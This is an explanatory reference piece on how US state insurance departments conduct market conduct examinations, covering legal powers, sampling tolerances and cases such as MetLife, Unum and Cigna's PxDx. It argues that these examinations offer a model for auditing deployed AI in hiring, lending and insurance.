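# Insurance market conduct examinations as a model for auditing deployed AI

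## What state insurance regulators do, and the argument for copying it

In the United States, each state regulates insurers through an insurance department, which has the power to inspect how they sell, price and underwrite policies (underwriting is deciding whom to cover and on what terms) and how they pay claims. Regulators call these inspections market conduct examinations. Insurers now use artificial intelligence in many of the decisions that examiners review, and the departments have started asking about it. Any authority that wants to audit AI systems already in use, for example in hiring or lending, could therefore copy their method.

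### Why the states regulate insurance, and what they regulate

The arrangement goes back to 1869, when the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that insurance was not interstate commerce and so fell outside Congress's power to regulate trade between the states. The Court reversed itself in 1944 in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, which made the states' authority uncertain. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, insurers, state regulators and state legislators all asked Congress to settle how far the states could go in taxing and regulating insurance. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which began as a bill from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators work together.

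Federal law ordinarily overrides state law where the two conflict. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, as set out in the United States Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), a federal statute does not override a state's insurance law "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance". The federal antitrust laws and the Federal Trade Commission Act apply to insurance only to the extent that the states do not regulate it themselves. The NAIC, in *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024), calls this a contingent delegation. Since January 2021 the antitrust laws have again covered health insurers, because Congress narrowed their exemption, with exceptions for activities such as pooling historical loss data.

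The NAIC cannot legislate. The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern it, and they use it to write model laws, handbooks and shared tools. A model law binds nobody until a state legislature enacts a version of it. Still, the drafting matters a good deal. Today's model rating laws descend from ones the regulators wrote through the NAIC in the years after 1945.

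State insurance departments do two different jobs. Solvency regulation examines an insurer's capital, reserves and investments to check that it will have the money to pay claims when they fall due. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) describes a solvency dispute from September 2026, in which the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' investments in private credit (loans made outside the banks and the public bond market). Conduct regulation examines whether the insurer treated its customers lawfully, including whether it described the policy honestly, charged a lawful price and paid the claim it owed. An insurer can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Conduct regulation offers a model for auditing AI because it examines how a firm's decisions affect people.

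Three kinds of statute carry most of the weight on that side. The NAIC (2023) outlines them in its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI:

- The Unfair Trade Practices Act forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts, and defines which practices fall under those names.
- The Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act sets standards for how an insurer investigates and settles claims, and forbids settlement practices that breach them.
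- The rating law for property and casualty insurance (cover for homes, cars and liability, among other things) forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Unfair discrimination means, roughly, treating people of like risk differently without justification.

Another model law, on market conduct surveillance, sets out the procedure departments follow, from the first screening of market data to a targeted examination of one company. Each state has its own versions of the model laws. In Wisconsin, for example, the ban on unfair trade practices is a section of the statutes on insurance marketing, while the claims standards are in the administrative code.

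### Auditing AI in use

Auditing deployed AI means checking, independently of the firm that runs it, what a system already in use has done to the people it affects. Before release, the developer or an outside evaluator tests the system on data or scenarios chosen for the purpose, to decide whether it is fit to launch. An auditor instead has to work with the inputs the system received in use and whatever the firm's staff did with the outputs.

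A model that tests well before release can become less accurate later. The NAIC's bulletin defines "model drift" as the decay of a model's performance over time as the data it receives in use come to differ from the data that trained it. For example, a model that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars may be accurate at launch, but two years later its estimates may be far too low because the price of parts has gone up, even if no one has changed the code. One check the NAIC suggests to insurers requires access to data from after launch, because it compares the model's performance on those data with its performance on data held back during development.

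The other reason to examine a system in use is that people decide what to do with its output. A claims adjuster may accept every figure a model produces or overrule half of them, and this affects how the customer is treated. Testing the model alone would not show what the adjuster does. The NAIC accordingly lists the extent of human involvement in the final decision among the factors an insurer should weigh when it sets its controls.

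### How widely insurers use AI

State regulators have surveyed four lines of business in succession, and the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the main results. The last column of the table matters for reading them because the surveys differed in whether they counted generalized linear models (GLMs) as AI. A GLM is a statistical model whose output comes from a readable list of factors and weights, and insurers have long used GLMs to price policies.

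| Line of insurance | Report published | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or explore AI | GLMs counted as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The percentages run together firms with a working system and firms that were only thinking about one. For health insurers it is possible to pull the two apart: the NAIC (2025) reported that 84% were currently using AI in some capacity. (The 84% has since caused some confusion. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, list it as the share that use, plan to use or explore AI, which the regulators' own memorandum puts at 86 insurers out of 93, or 92%.)

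Comparisons between lines of insurance are shaky. Life insurers had the lowest figure even under the wider definition, so the definition used for auto insurers could not have raised it. But auto insurers answered in 2021 and health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025, and AI changed a lot in between. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner and chair of the NAIC working group behind the surveys, has conceded as much, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*.

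Insurers' use of AI also varies by line. Cole and colleagues tabulate the surveys by operation, again counting plans and explorations along with actual use. Among auto insurers, 80% reported AI in claims and only 31% in underwriting. Among life insurers, 75% reported it in underwriting. Claims uses include reading accident photographs and estimating a claim's final cost, and pricing uses include scoring risks. Health insurers also use AI for prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, counted 52 companies that reported AI for approving requests in individual plans and nine that reported it for denying them.

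The health survey was also the first to cover in any detail how insurers check their own systems. Of those that answered, 63 said they tested for model drift and 25 said they did not, while 59 said they audited their models and 25 said they did not. So a sizeable minority of large health insurers had no internal audit for a regulator to inspect.

Newer figures come from the industry and its advisers. In March, Insurance Journal (2026) reported on a survey by the consultancy WTW in which every personal auto insurer and nearly every home insurer already used advanced pricing analytics, a broader category than AI. In April, the rating agency AM Best found that 41% of more than 150 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on an insurer's behalf) were actively using AI across core business, according to *Insurers Eye AI Gains as Data, Security Hurdles Persist* (2026). By October,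 Moody's put the share of North American insurers and brokers with AI in production across core operations at two-thirds (Recamara, 2026, *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*). The surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't be read as a trend, but they leave little doubt that an examiner who opens an insurer's files today will often be looking at decisions in which AI had a part.

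### The argument for copying the toolkit

Insurance regulators hold that their existing law already covers decisions made with AI. According to the NAIC, an insurer must comply with the conduct statutes however it reaches a decision, and regulators can investigate its use of AI like the rest of its conduct. Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's commissioner, took the same position in March 2025 when the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance issued *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), with Wisconsin's own statutes in place of the model ones. In Hilton (2025), *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, Iowa commissioner Doug Ommen presents the NAIC's new AI questionnaire for examiners as one more option within the examinations that states already conduct. Twelve states have been trying out the questionnaire in 2026, and PYMNTS's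 *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) states that it is not a new insurance law.

Not all the regulators consider the present law final. When announcing the health survey, Humphreys also invited comment on whether the NAIC should pursue a model law with more detail on governance, transparency and consumer protection. These officials' claims are about insurers, and applying them to audits of deployed AI in general takes a longer argument, which this reference reconstructs as six premises. None of the regulators named here has put the case in this form.

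1. **The regulator can compel access.** An insurer needs a state's authorization to do business there, and in return the department can demand whatever documents and information it considers relevant. An auditor of AI with the same power would not depend on the goodwill of the firm under audit, or on what that firm chose to publish.

2. **Harm shows up in records and samples.** Policies and claims leave files. Examiners draw a sample, count the errors and infer from the error rate how the company generally behaves. The same reasoning works for an AI system if its decisions leave a usable record and if the harmful ones are common enough, and recognizable enough, to turn up in a sample.

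3. **Complaints and filings point to the right firms.** No department can examine every insurer every year, so analysts screen complaints and company data to decide where to look. This assumes that people who have suffered harm tend to know it and say so, or that the harm leaves a trace in the numbers a company reports.

4. **The forbidden conduct can be defined and measured.** An examiner needs a rule to hold the file against. For a claim that may be a standard for how the insurer investigates and settles it; for a price it is the ban on unfair discrimination. Auditing AI by this method requires rules of the same kind, precise enough that two auditors with the same evidence would usually reach the same finding.

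5. **Governance documents are evidence of how a system behaves.** The NAIC expects each insurer to keep a written program of controls over its AI, and examiners can ask for the program, the inventory of models and the results of validation. Reading these is worth an auditor's time only if firms with sound controls on paper tend to have systems that treat people properly.

6. **The examined firm controls the system.** The insurer makes the decision in law and answers for it. The examination presumes that it can also explain the system behind the decision, produce the evidence about it and change it when the regulator orders a correction, even where another company built the model.

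If all six hold for an AI system, a regulator can audit it in use with tools that insurance departments already have. If one fails, the severity depends on which one. A regulator with misleading complaint data can still examine firms chosen at random, but one that cannot compel access cannot conduct an examination at all.

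## How a market conduct examination works

The first two premises, that the regulator can compel access and that harm shows up in samples, come from how departments conduct a single examination. The NAIC's annually revised *Market Regulation Handbook* sets out the procedure in detail. The 2017 edition covers the process from the decision to examine a company to the follow-up visit, and lists the standards examiners apply to each part of an insurer's business.

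Like a model law, the Handbook isn't binding until a state adopts it. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Procedures manuals*, the state's commissioner adopts the Handbook by rule for all market conduct oversight, along with the NAIC's standard data request and any later amendments to either. The NAIC can therefore change the procedures Washington's examiners use without a vote in the legislature.

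The legal powers come from statutes. Many states have enacted the NAIC's *Model Law on Examinations* (1999) or a similar law. The NAIC wrote it mainly for solvency examinations, but its confidentiality rules also cover market conduct. The Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law deals only with conduct. Besides setting out the path from screening to examination, it was meant to give commissioners a wider choice of responses and help states coordinate, according to the NAIC's *Project History* (2004). The NAIC adopted it in 2004 jointly with the National Conference of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers. By the end of 2005, NCOIL had agreed to reconsider it because state legislatures had not taken it up, as PropertyCasualty360's *NCOIL Rethinking Market Conduct Model* (2005) reported. NCOIL (2006) then adopted its own model act, which it readopted in November 2025.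 The procedure described below is therefore a common standard that each state follows more or less closely.

### Choosing a company, and whether to examine it

Some states' laws require examinations at regular intervals. Other examinations start with a warning sign. Staff review complaints, price and policy filings, market share, earlier examination results and information from other states, then write a memorandum to justify the examination they propose. The NAIC considers routine examinations useful too, because they may detect problems that the usual indicators miss.

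A department can often resolve a concern without an examination. The Handbook describes a range of lesser actions and gives examples of when each would be enough.

| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Letter | Tell an insurer that its complaint ratio is rising |
| Questionnaire | Ask how it values cars damaged beyond repair |
| Interview | Ask an underwriting manager how the company uses customers' loss history |
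| Data request | Get a health insurer's claims data to check whether it pays on time |
| Review of written procedures | Read the company's guidelines on customer privacy |
| Review of self-audits | Find out which areas the company has checked for itself in the past year |

A department can use these responses in any order. It can go straight to an examination, or to a cease and desist order if it thinks harm is imminent, but the NAIC advises it to choose the least intrusive response that will work.

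Written procedures only show what staff are supposed to do, so the NAIC suggests also checking a few files to see whether staff follow them. Examiners can ask for a company's internal audits too, but if regulators punish insurers for the mistakes those audits uncover, insurers may stop looking for mistakes. The NAIC suggests that examiners could consider learning what the audit program covers without reading the results. A regulator who asked for an AI developer's internal test results would face the same trade-off.

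If the department decides to examine a company, it sets the scope. A comprehensive examination covers most or all of the company's dealings with customers, while a targeted one covers one or two areas, such as claims. Examiners may work at the company's offices or remotely, and several states may examine a company together.

### The call letter and the data

The department sends the company a letter announcing the examination at least 60 days before it starts. The letter gives the examination's scope, legal basis, dates and billing arrangements, and asks for procedure manuals, policy forms, complaint registers and lists of claims and policies. The company names a coordinator to deal with the examiners. A department can skip the notice if it has reason to think the company would destroy or invent records. Some states add protections for the company. For example, Colorado's statute, which Counsel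 Stack reproduces, requires the regulator to estimate the cost and length of the examination in a work plan and to explain any later expansion of the scope in writing.

A company cannot decline an examination. The NAIC's Model Law on Examinations gives examiners "timely, convenient and free access" to the company's records, including computer records, and requires employees to help. Refusal is grounds for suspending or not renewing the company's license. Examiners can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. The commissioner can also examine any other person or business if the examination requires it. In principle, this includes the company's suppliers, although the NAIC warns that forcing someone outside the state to cooperate may require going to court. Companies sometimes withhold documents as legally privileged. Examiners then ask for the company's position in writing and take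 it to the department's lawyers.

Examiners pick their sample from the company's full list of claims or policies for the period, so this list is the most important thing the company hands over. If it leaves some claims out, no sample will find the errors in them. The NAIC gives the example of a company whose programmers cut 500,000 policies down to a list of 500, from which the examiners choose 50. The short list might omit a whole ZIP code, or every claim closed without payment. Examiners can check a list by comparing its totals with the company's annual financial statement and by looking for duplicates, gaps and impossible values.

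Examiners can answer some questions without sampling. With audit software, they can take every cancellation notice in the period, count the days between the mailing date and the date the policy ended, and flag those that gave too few days' notice. But the software can only test what the company recorded in a data field, and examiners still have to check some of the recorded dates against the documents. A person usually has to read the file to decide whether the company had a good reason to deny a claim.

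### Reviewing the files

The NAIC's definition of a claim file includes the notice of the claim, police and inspection reports, the adjuster's log, repair estimates, correspondence with the claimant, the record of payment and "any other documentation necessary to support claim-handling activity". That last category is broad enough to include an AI model's output, if the company kept it.

Examiners compare each file with numbered standards. Claims Standard 1 requires the company to first contact the claimant within the time the law allows, Standard 2 requires a timely investigation, and Standard 3 requires a timely resolution. For every standard, the Handbook lists the documents to read, the model laws that apply and the points to check. To test Standard 1, examiners count the days from when the company learned of the claim to when it first responded, and compare the total with the state's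 limit. They exclude delays outside the company's control, such as those caused by an uncooperative policyholder. When measuring compliance with a standard as a whole, they count a file that fails it in several ways as one failure.

Deadlines are easy to examine because the examiner can measure how long the company took. Underwriting Standard 7, which prohibits insurers from refusing cover in an unfairly discriminatory way, is much harder to examine. The examiner checks that the company gave valid reasons, documented them and followed its own guidelines. The only instruction on discrimination itself is to "Review for any unfairly discriminatory practices," which two examiners could easily apply differently.

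Examiners also talk to staff. They might ask a claims handler, under oath if necessary, what instructions the company gives for problematic claims. The NAIC wants examiners to find out for themselves how a company selects its risks rather than rely on the company's description.

### From criticism to penalty

When an examiner finds an apparent violation, they send the company a written form, known as a criticism or "crit sheet". The company then has a set time to admit the error or explain it, for example by producing a missing document or showing that the examiner misread the file. The reply becomes part of the record. After reviewing the files, the examiners discuss the findings with the company's management and then draft the report.

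Reports come in two forms. A report by exception covers only the failures, with the sample size and the number of files in error for each. A report by test lists every test the examiners applied and the company's result on each. The exception format is shorter and older, but the report by test would be the better model for AI audits, because a report by exception that finds no failures doesn't show readers which tests the examiners ran.

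Under the Model Law on Examinations, the lead examiner files the report under oath within 60 days of finishing the examination, and the company then has up to 30 days to respond. Within another 30 days, the commissioner must adopt the report, with or without changes, send it back for more work, or call a hearing. The company can appeal the commissioner's order. Each of the company's directors must swear that they received the adopted report, which makes it hard for the board to claim later that it didn't know about the problems the report describes.

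The department, not the examiner, decides on the consequences. It may take no action, agree a consent order with the company, impose a fine, or require restitution, which compensates customers for their losses. It can combine a fine with restitution. Where the error was systematic, the department can have the insurer search its own records for everyone affected, because the sample contains only a fraction of them. A re-examination later checks whether the company did what it was told. If the department doubts that the improvement will last, the NAIC suggests a series of targeted examinations over a longer period.

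### Who pays, and what becomes public

The company usually pays much of the cost. Under the Model Law on Examinations, it pays for any outside lawyers, actuaries or other specialists the commissioner brings in, and each state's funding law determines how the rest is paid. The NAIC's suggested expenses for examiners include lodging, meals and a trip home every other weekend.

Insurers have long objected to the cost of examinations. In 2003 the insurer UnumProvident complained that fees for a single state's examination had exceeded $1 million, and blamed the use of outside contractors, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NCOIL Market Conduct Model Receives Airing* (2003). UnumProvident also said that as many as 14 states had examined its companies at the same time. A year later, Insurance Journal reported that insurers' lobbyists also complained that examiners too often looked only for technical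 violations and not for willful misconduct. The NAIC responds that technical faults, such as confusion over which rate plan to use, can be a sign that a company has poor control over its products.

Charging the company would suit AI audits because a regulator could hire specialists its own budget would not cover. But charging the company also gives it a reason to contest the scope of the examination, and gives contractors a reason to widen it. In the Model Law on Examinations, the NAIC asks states to choose a funding method that does not influence which companies they examine or how they examine them.

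The commissioner may make the report public after adopting it and letting a waiting period pass. The working papers, including the documents that the company supplied, stay confidential. Private litigants cannot subpoena them from the department, and the company keeps any legal privilege over documents it hands over. Regulators may share the papers with other states and with law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential, and a commissioner may disclose them in regulatory or legal action. These rules make it easier for a company to show an examiner a trade secret, such as the workings of a pricing model, but they also prevent a customer or researcher who reads the published error rate from checking the files behind it.

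### Tolerance levels and the general business practice

Some insurance laws apply to each act separately, so a company that sells policies without a license breaks the law with each sale. Under the model laws on unfair claims and trade practices, however, a company is in violation if it commits the forbidden act "with such frequency to indicate a general business practice". Many states use this wording or something similar.

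Examiners need to know how frequent violations must be to count as a general business practice of breaking the law. The NAIC's benchmarks are error rates of 7% for claims and 10% for other practices. A rate above the benchmark creates a presumption that the company has such a practice. The NAIC describes both figures as historical and urges states to use them for uniformity.

Examiners use error rates to infer a company's business practices. One late payment may be a clerk's mistake. But if one in ten randomly chosen files shows the same fault, the cause is more likely to be how the company trains, instructs or staffs its claims department than a series of unrelated mistakes. Because the sample is random, examiners can also estimate the error rate in the files they didn't open, within a margin of error.

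The 7% figure also has a purely statistical use, as the tolerance level for a first, small sample. Where an insurer has 10,000 claims or more, the NAIC recommends a first sample of about 109 files. If the true error rate were 7%, such a sample would contain seven or eight errors on average, and would contain three or fewer only 4.8% of the time. An examiner who finds three errors or fewer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 7%, and can stop. With four errors the examiner can no longer rule out 7%, and draws a larger second sample to estimate the actual rate. (For other practices, the first sample is 116 files and the seventh error triggers the second.)

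A company can fail the first stage with four errors in 109 files, a rate of 3.7%, which is well below the legal benchmark. A claims department with a true error rate of 3% would fail about four times in ten. The NAIC accepts these false alarms because it is more concerned about missing a company that breaks the law.

A rate below 7% does not permit an insurer to break the law. The NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14* (2014), a draft of the sampling rules, included a warning that the tolerance levels "do not establish a safe harbor", because the point had caused confusion. The 2017 Handbook omits the warning.

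### When the errors fall on a small group

A low overall error rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose an insurer settles 50,000 car claims in a year and uses a model to estimate repair costs. Cars more than twenty years old make up 3% of the claims, or 1,500. The model gets 20% of its estimates wrong for these cars and makes no errors on other cars. The insurer therefore settles 300 claims for the wrong amount, an overall error rate of 0.6%.

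An examiner draws 100 files at random from all the claims. Each has a 99.4% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.994^100, or about 55%, and the chance of finding at least one error is about 45%. The sample's error rate would exceed 7% only if it contained at least eight errors, which has a probability of about one in five million. The NAIC's first-stage test is more sensitive, since four errors in 109 files are enough to trigger a second sample, but a second sample would still be triggered in fewer than one in 200 examinations.

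| Files drawn from | Sample size | Errors expected | Chance of at least one error | Chance that the error rate exceeds 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100 | 0.6 | 45% | About 1 in 5 million |
| All claims | 500 | 3 | 95% | Practically zero |
| Claims for old cars | 100 | 20 | Practically certain | Over 99.9% |

A larger sample from all claims does not solve the problem. With 500 files, the examiner will probably see at least one error, but the estimated error rate will still be around 0.6%. Reading all 50,000 files would give exactly 0.6%, far below the benchmark, even though the insurer had paid 300 people the wrong amount.

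Drawing 100 files from claims on old cars takes no more work than drawing 100 from all claims, and it would turn up about 20 errors. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or about 8 percentage points. The true error rate for old cars is therefore probably between 12% and 28%, well above 7%.

The NAIC warns that large all-purpose samples "usually fail in testing specifics". In its example, an examiner draws 500 fire claims from the whole country and gets only seven from the state of interest. The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the examiner draws a separate random sample from each group and weights the results by group size when combining them. An examiner may also sample just one group, as long as they choose files at random within it and limit their conclusions to that group.

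The Handbook does not directly settle whether a fault in 3% of an insurer's claims is a *general* business practice, and an insurer could reasonably object that it is not. But the NAIC accepts a sample from a single area when the examiner is testing for redlining (refusing or restricting cover by neighborhood), which suggests that the practice can be as narrow as the treatment of one group. In states without the frequency test, each wrong payment may be a violation on its own.

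Premise 2 therefore holds only if the examiner knows where to look. In the example, the age of the car is in the file, so an examiner who suspected a problem with old cars could sort by it. But the examiner would need a reason to suspect one, perhaps complaints or some knowledge of how the model works. Checking every group by hand is impractical. If each file records 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 760 groups that share a particular pair of answers, and taking 100 files from each could mean 76,000 reviews. A computer could search that many groups quickly, but some would look bad by chance, and the search only works where the error itself is visible in the data, as a late payment is. A wrong estimate may not be visible until someone compares it with what the repair should have cost.

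### One model in place of many adjusters

The Handbook's sampling methods suit a company where people make the decisions. Adjusters' errors vary. One adjuster misses a deadline in a busy week and another misreads a deductible, but a colleague may get the next similar claim right. A random sample will pick up these scattered errors at roughly the rate they occur. When human errors cluster, it is often around a person or a place. The NAIC notes that bad claim practices may reflect the influence of one regional manager, and that the files on a single shelf may all belong to one adjuster. An examiner can sort files by office or adjuster without knowing in advance what the fault is.

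A fixed model repeats its errors. If it undervalues repairs to one kind of car, it does so in every similar case, in every office, until someone changes it. Comparing offices would not reveal the error, because they all use the same model. The cases it gets wrong may also share only a combination of inputs that a claims manager would not recognize as a pattern.

The repetition can also help the examiner. One wrong estimate from a fixed model is good evidence that it got similar claims wrong too, whereas one late letter from an adjuster is weak evidence about the adjuster's next letter. The examiner can ask the insurer to pull all of the similar claims, or to run the model again on altered inputs. The 45% chance of catching a single error in the example is therefore more useful than it would be with human adjusters, if the examiner follows the error up. An examiner who only records one error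 in 100 files, which is well within tolerance, will miss the other 299 errors.

The contrast has limits. Adjusters can all make the same mistake if the company's manual contains a wrong instruction, and some AI systems give different answers to the same input. Insurers also update their models, and adjusters overrule the models' estimates. To trace a wrong payment to its cause, the examiner would need to know which version of the model produced the estimate and what the adjuster did with it. The file will show this only if the insurer chose to record it.

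## What examinations have caught and what they have missed

State examiners have obtained billions of dollars for policyholders and their families in two nationwide investigations since 2003. But examiners also read one insurer's denied claims and approved its handling of them less than two years before every state joined an investigation of that insurer's denials. When examinations succeeded, someone outside the insurance department had usually noticed the problem first.

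### Life insurance that nobody had claimed

The Social Security Administration compiles the Death Master File, a list of almost everyone in the United States for whom there is a death certificate. Life insurers license the file, and many of them also sell annuities, which pay an income until the customer dies. They used the file to stop paying annuity customers who had died. Many insurers did not run the same check on their life insurance customers, though it would have shown them which customers had died and therefore which families they owed money.

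California's state controller, who collects unclaimed property for the state and does not regulate insurers, began auditing MetLife in 2008. *Unclaimed Life Insurance Benefits Payout to Beneficiaries* (California Department of Insurance, 2018) reports the audit's preliminary finding that for two decades MetLife had failed to pay some benefits even when it knew that the customer was dead. It kept deducting premiums from the policy until the cash ran out, and then canceled the policy. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Group Looks At Uniform System For Unclaimed Policies* traces the issue to the controller's audit of John Hancock, in which an outside vendor reviewed the company's books.

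Insurance regulators then moved quickly. Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation was the first of them to reach a settlement, and its *Life Claim Settlement Practices* calls that settlement the catalyst for a national task force. The NAIC announced the task force in May 2011 in *State Regulators to Review Life Insurance Payment Practices*, and California's commissioner and controller held a public hearing on MetLife the same month.

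Six lead states examined the 40 largest life insurance groups, going back to 1992. They asked for extracts of policy and annuity data, claims manuals, internal audit reports, board minutes and executives' emails. By the end of 2018, 27 groups with about 80% of the market had settled, the examiners had cleared four, and nine examinations were still open. The insurers that settled paid about $180 million to the states, including $40 million from MetLife, and $9.7 billion to beneficiaries. The $9.7 billion probably overstates what the examinations added, because some families would presumably have claimed the money eventually and this account comes from the California Department of Insurance, which helped lead the investigation.

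Examiners could not have found the practice through an ordinary file sample, because they draw claim files from a list of claims, and a widow who does not know that her husband had a policy never makes a claim or complains. They found the missing payments by asking how each company used the same data in two parts of its business. The companies were well able to match their policies against the file. According to the *Multistate MetLife Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2012), which the National Association of Attorneys General publishes, MetLife had done so for most of its individual life policies in 2007 and identified more than $50 million in death benefits for beneficiaries and another $30 million in unclaimed benefits. An auditor of AI would face the same difficulty when the harm comes from something the system failed to do, such as show a job advertisement to an older applicant.

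Insurers argued that a life policy pays when someone files a claim. In *Life Insurance, Unclaimed Property*, the American Council of Life Insurers defended the "vital and historic role" of the claims process and objected to comparisons between using the file to prevent fraud and using it to help beneficiaries. Two smaller insurers, Kemper and Thrivent, fought the states in court. The 27 settlements changed the insurers' future practices but did not determine whether the old practice had been illegal.

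### Unum, examined twice

UnumProvident, formed by a merger in 1999, was the largest American provider of disability insurance, which replaces the income of people too ill or injured to work. Before the merger, Maine's regulators received a confidential report that correctly predicted changes in how the company would handle claims, according to MaineBiz's *Business Maine* (2004). They let the merger go ahead on conditions, including that the company file its claims manuals and a plan for better compliance.

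Maine then examined Unum, the group's largest insurer. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Market Conduct Report of Examination as of June 30, 2001* (2002) covers two and a half years. The examiners randomly sampled 50 of 572 denied claims, spread across seven kinds of insurance. They concluded that Unum appeared to be "appropriately denying claims", noticed no unusual pattern in complaints about it, and saw no sign that it was forcing claimants to sue. They also confirmed that Unum had filed all the documents the merger order required.

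The examiners found that ten of the 50 files, or 20%, had no copy of the final denial letter, against a tolerance level of 7%. Four of those ten contained nothing to show why Unum had denied the claim. The examiners treated the gaps as a record-keeping problem and said that Unum should review how it kept documents. In hindsight, it is hard to see how they could have judged the four unexplained denials to be appropriate.

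UnumProvident faced a class action in 2002, and the press reported almost 3,000 lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's *Multi-State, $120M Agreement with UnumProvident Requires Reassessing Claims Back to 1997* (2004). Customers complained to regulators, and Georgia fined the company $1 million in March 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Multistate UnumProvident Settlement Approved; $15 Million Fine Levied* (2004). Massachusetts began examining one of the group's insurers, while Tennessee looked at disability claims that had ended in litigation. In September 2003 the two states and Maine started a joint examination, which all the other states joined.

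This time the examiners looked only at long-term disability claims, and they asked how the company weighed medical evidence. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Information About the UnumProvident Settlement Concerning Disability Income Claim Handling Practices* lists four concerns:

- The company relied too much on its own medical staff.
- It read the reports of claimants' doctors and independent examiners unfairly.
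- It failed to consider the claimant's whole medical condition.
- It put too much of the burden on claimants to justify their benefits.

A claim file can contain a letter that was sent promptly and gives a reason, and still have any of these faults. To find them, an examiner has to read the medical reports and judge whether the company read them fairly. The faults were much the same at each of the group's insurers and claims offices, so comparing offices would not have revealed them.

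The regulators settled with UnumProvident in November 2004 without making formal findings, because they expected the company to contest any findings at length. UnumProvident paid a $15 million fine, added directors whom the regulators approved, changed its claims procedures and agreed to reassess old denials. It would owe another $145 million if examiners later found error rates above the tolerance level. California and Montana declined to join. California reached its own settlement a year later, which extended the reassessment to about 24,000 more claims, according to Claims Journal's *UnumProvident Settles with CDI on Disability Claims Handling Practices* (2005).

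The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Report of the Multistate Market Conduct Examination* (2008) gives the results of the reassessment.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Notices mailed to claimants | 290,903 |
| Claimants who asked for a reassessment | 79,396 |
| Claimants who completed the forms | 23,190 |
| Decisions reversed in whole or in part | 9,672 |
| Additional benefits, paid or reserved | $676.2 million |

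The company reversed 41.7% of the decisions it reassessed, but this is not the error rate for all its denials. People with strong cases were probably more likely to complete the forms. Under the settlement, which appears in the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Report of the Targeted Multistate Market Conduct Examination* (2004), the new claims unit also considered current information that the first adjuster may not have had. Even so, thousands of reversals are hard to reconcile with Maine's 2002 finding. Maine's examiners had seen only local claims, and if they divided their 50 files evenly, they read about seven on long-term group disability.

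The follow-up examination found error rates between 0% and 4% in 300 files, so the company avoided the larger fine. But only about 8% of the people who received a notice had their claim reassessed, which suggests that restitution will miss most customers if they have to fill in forms to get it.

### Denials that journalists exposed

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article described PxDx, a program that checks whether the treatment on a health insurance claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna accepts it. When they did not match, a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, involved no AI,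 and applied to common, inexpensive services that patients had already received.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. An examiner who drew 100 of the files would have been looking at two minutes of medical review, probably without knowing it. A single file would normally show a diagnosis, a treatment, a reason for the denial and a doctor's name, all of which look proper. The practice becomes obvious only when someone sorts the denials by doctor and time of signing, or asks a doctor under oath how the reviews work. Examiners can do both, but only for state-regulated plans. Many large employers pay for their workers' care themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance regulation.

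A congressional committee questioned Cigna in May 2023, and customers filed a class action in California that July. California later passed a law, in force since January 2025, that allows only physicians and other qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. Enforcing it will require checking more than signatures, because Cigna's doctors had signed the PxDx denials.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict was harder for state examiners to reach. The model uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving the hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that insurers were using the model's estimates to stop paying for care, and that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. That November, the families of two patients who had died filed a class action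 in Minnesota. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the denials were wrongful.

The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for the federal government. States may license these insurers and supervise their solvency, but federal law overrides most other state rules, so examiners could not have judged the denials by state claims standards. Since 2024, the federal Medicare agency has required the plans to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

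An auditor with jurisdiction would still have learned little from single files. Payment for one patient might stop on the day the model predicted because the prediction was right, but if that happened for nearly every patient, the staff were probably following the model. An auditor can also learn from overall denial rates. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

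### State Farm after the Los Angeles fires

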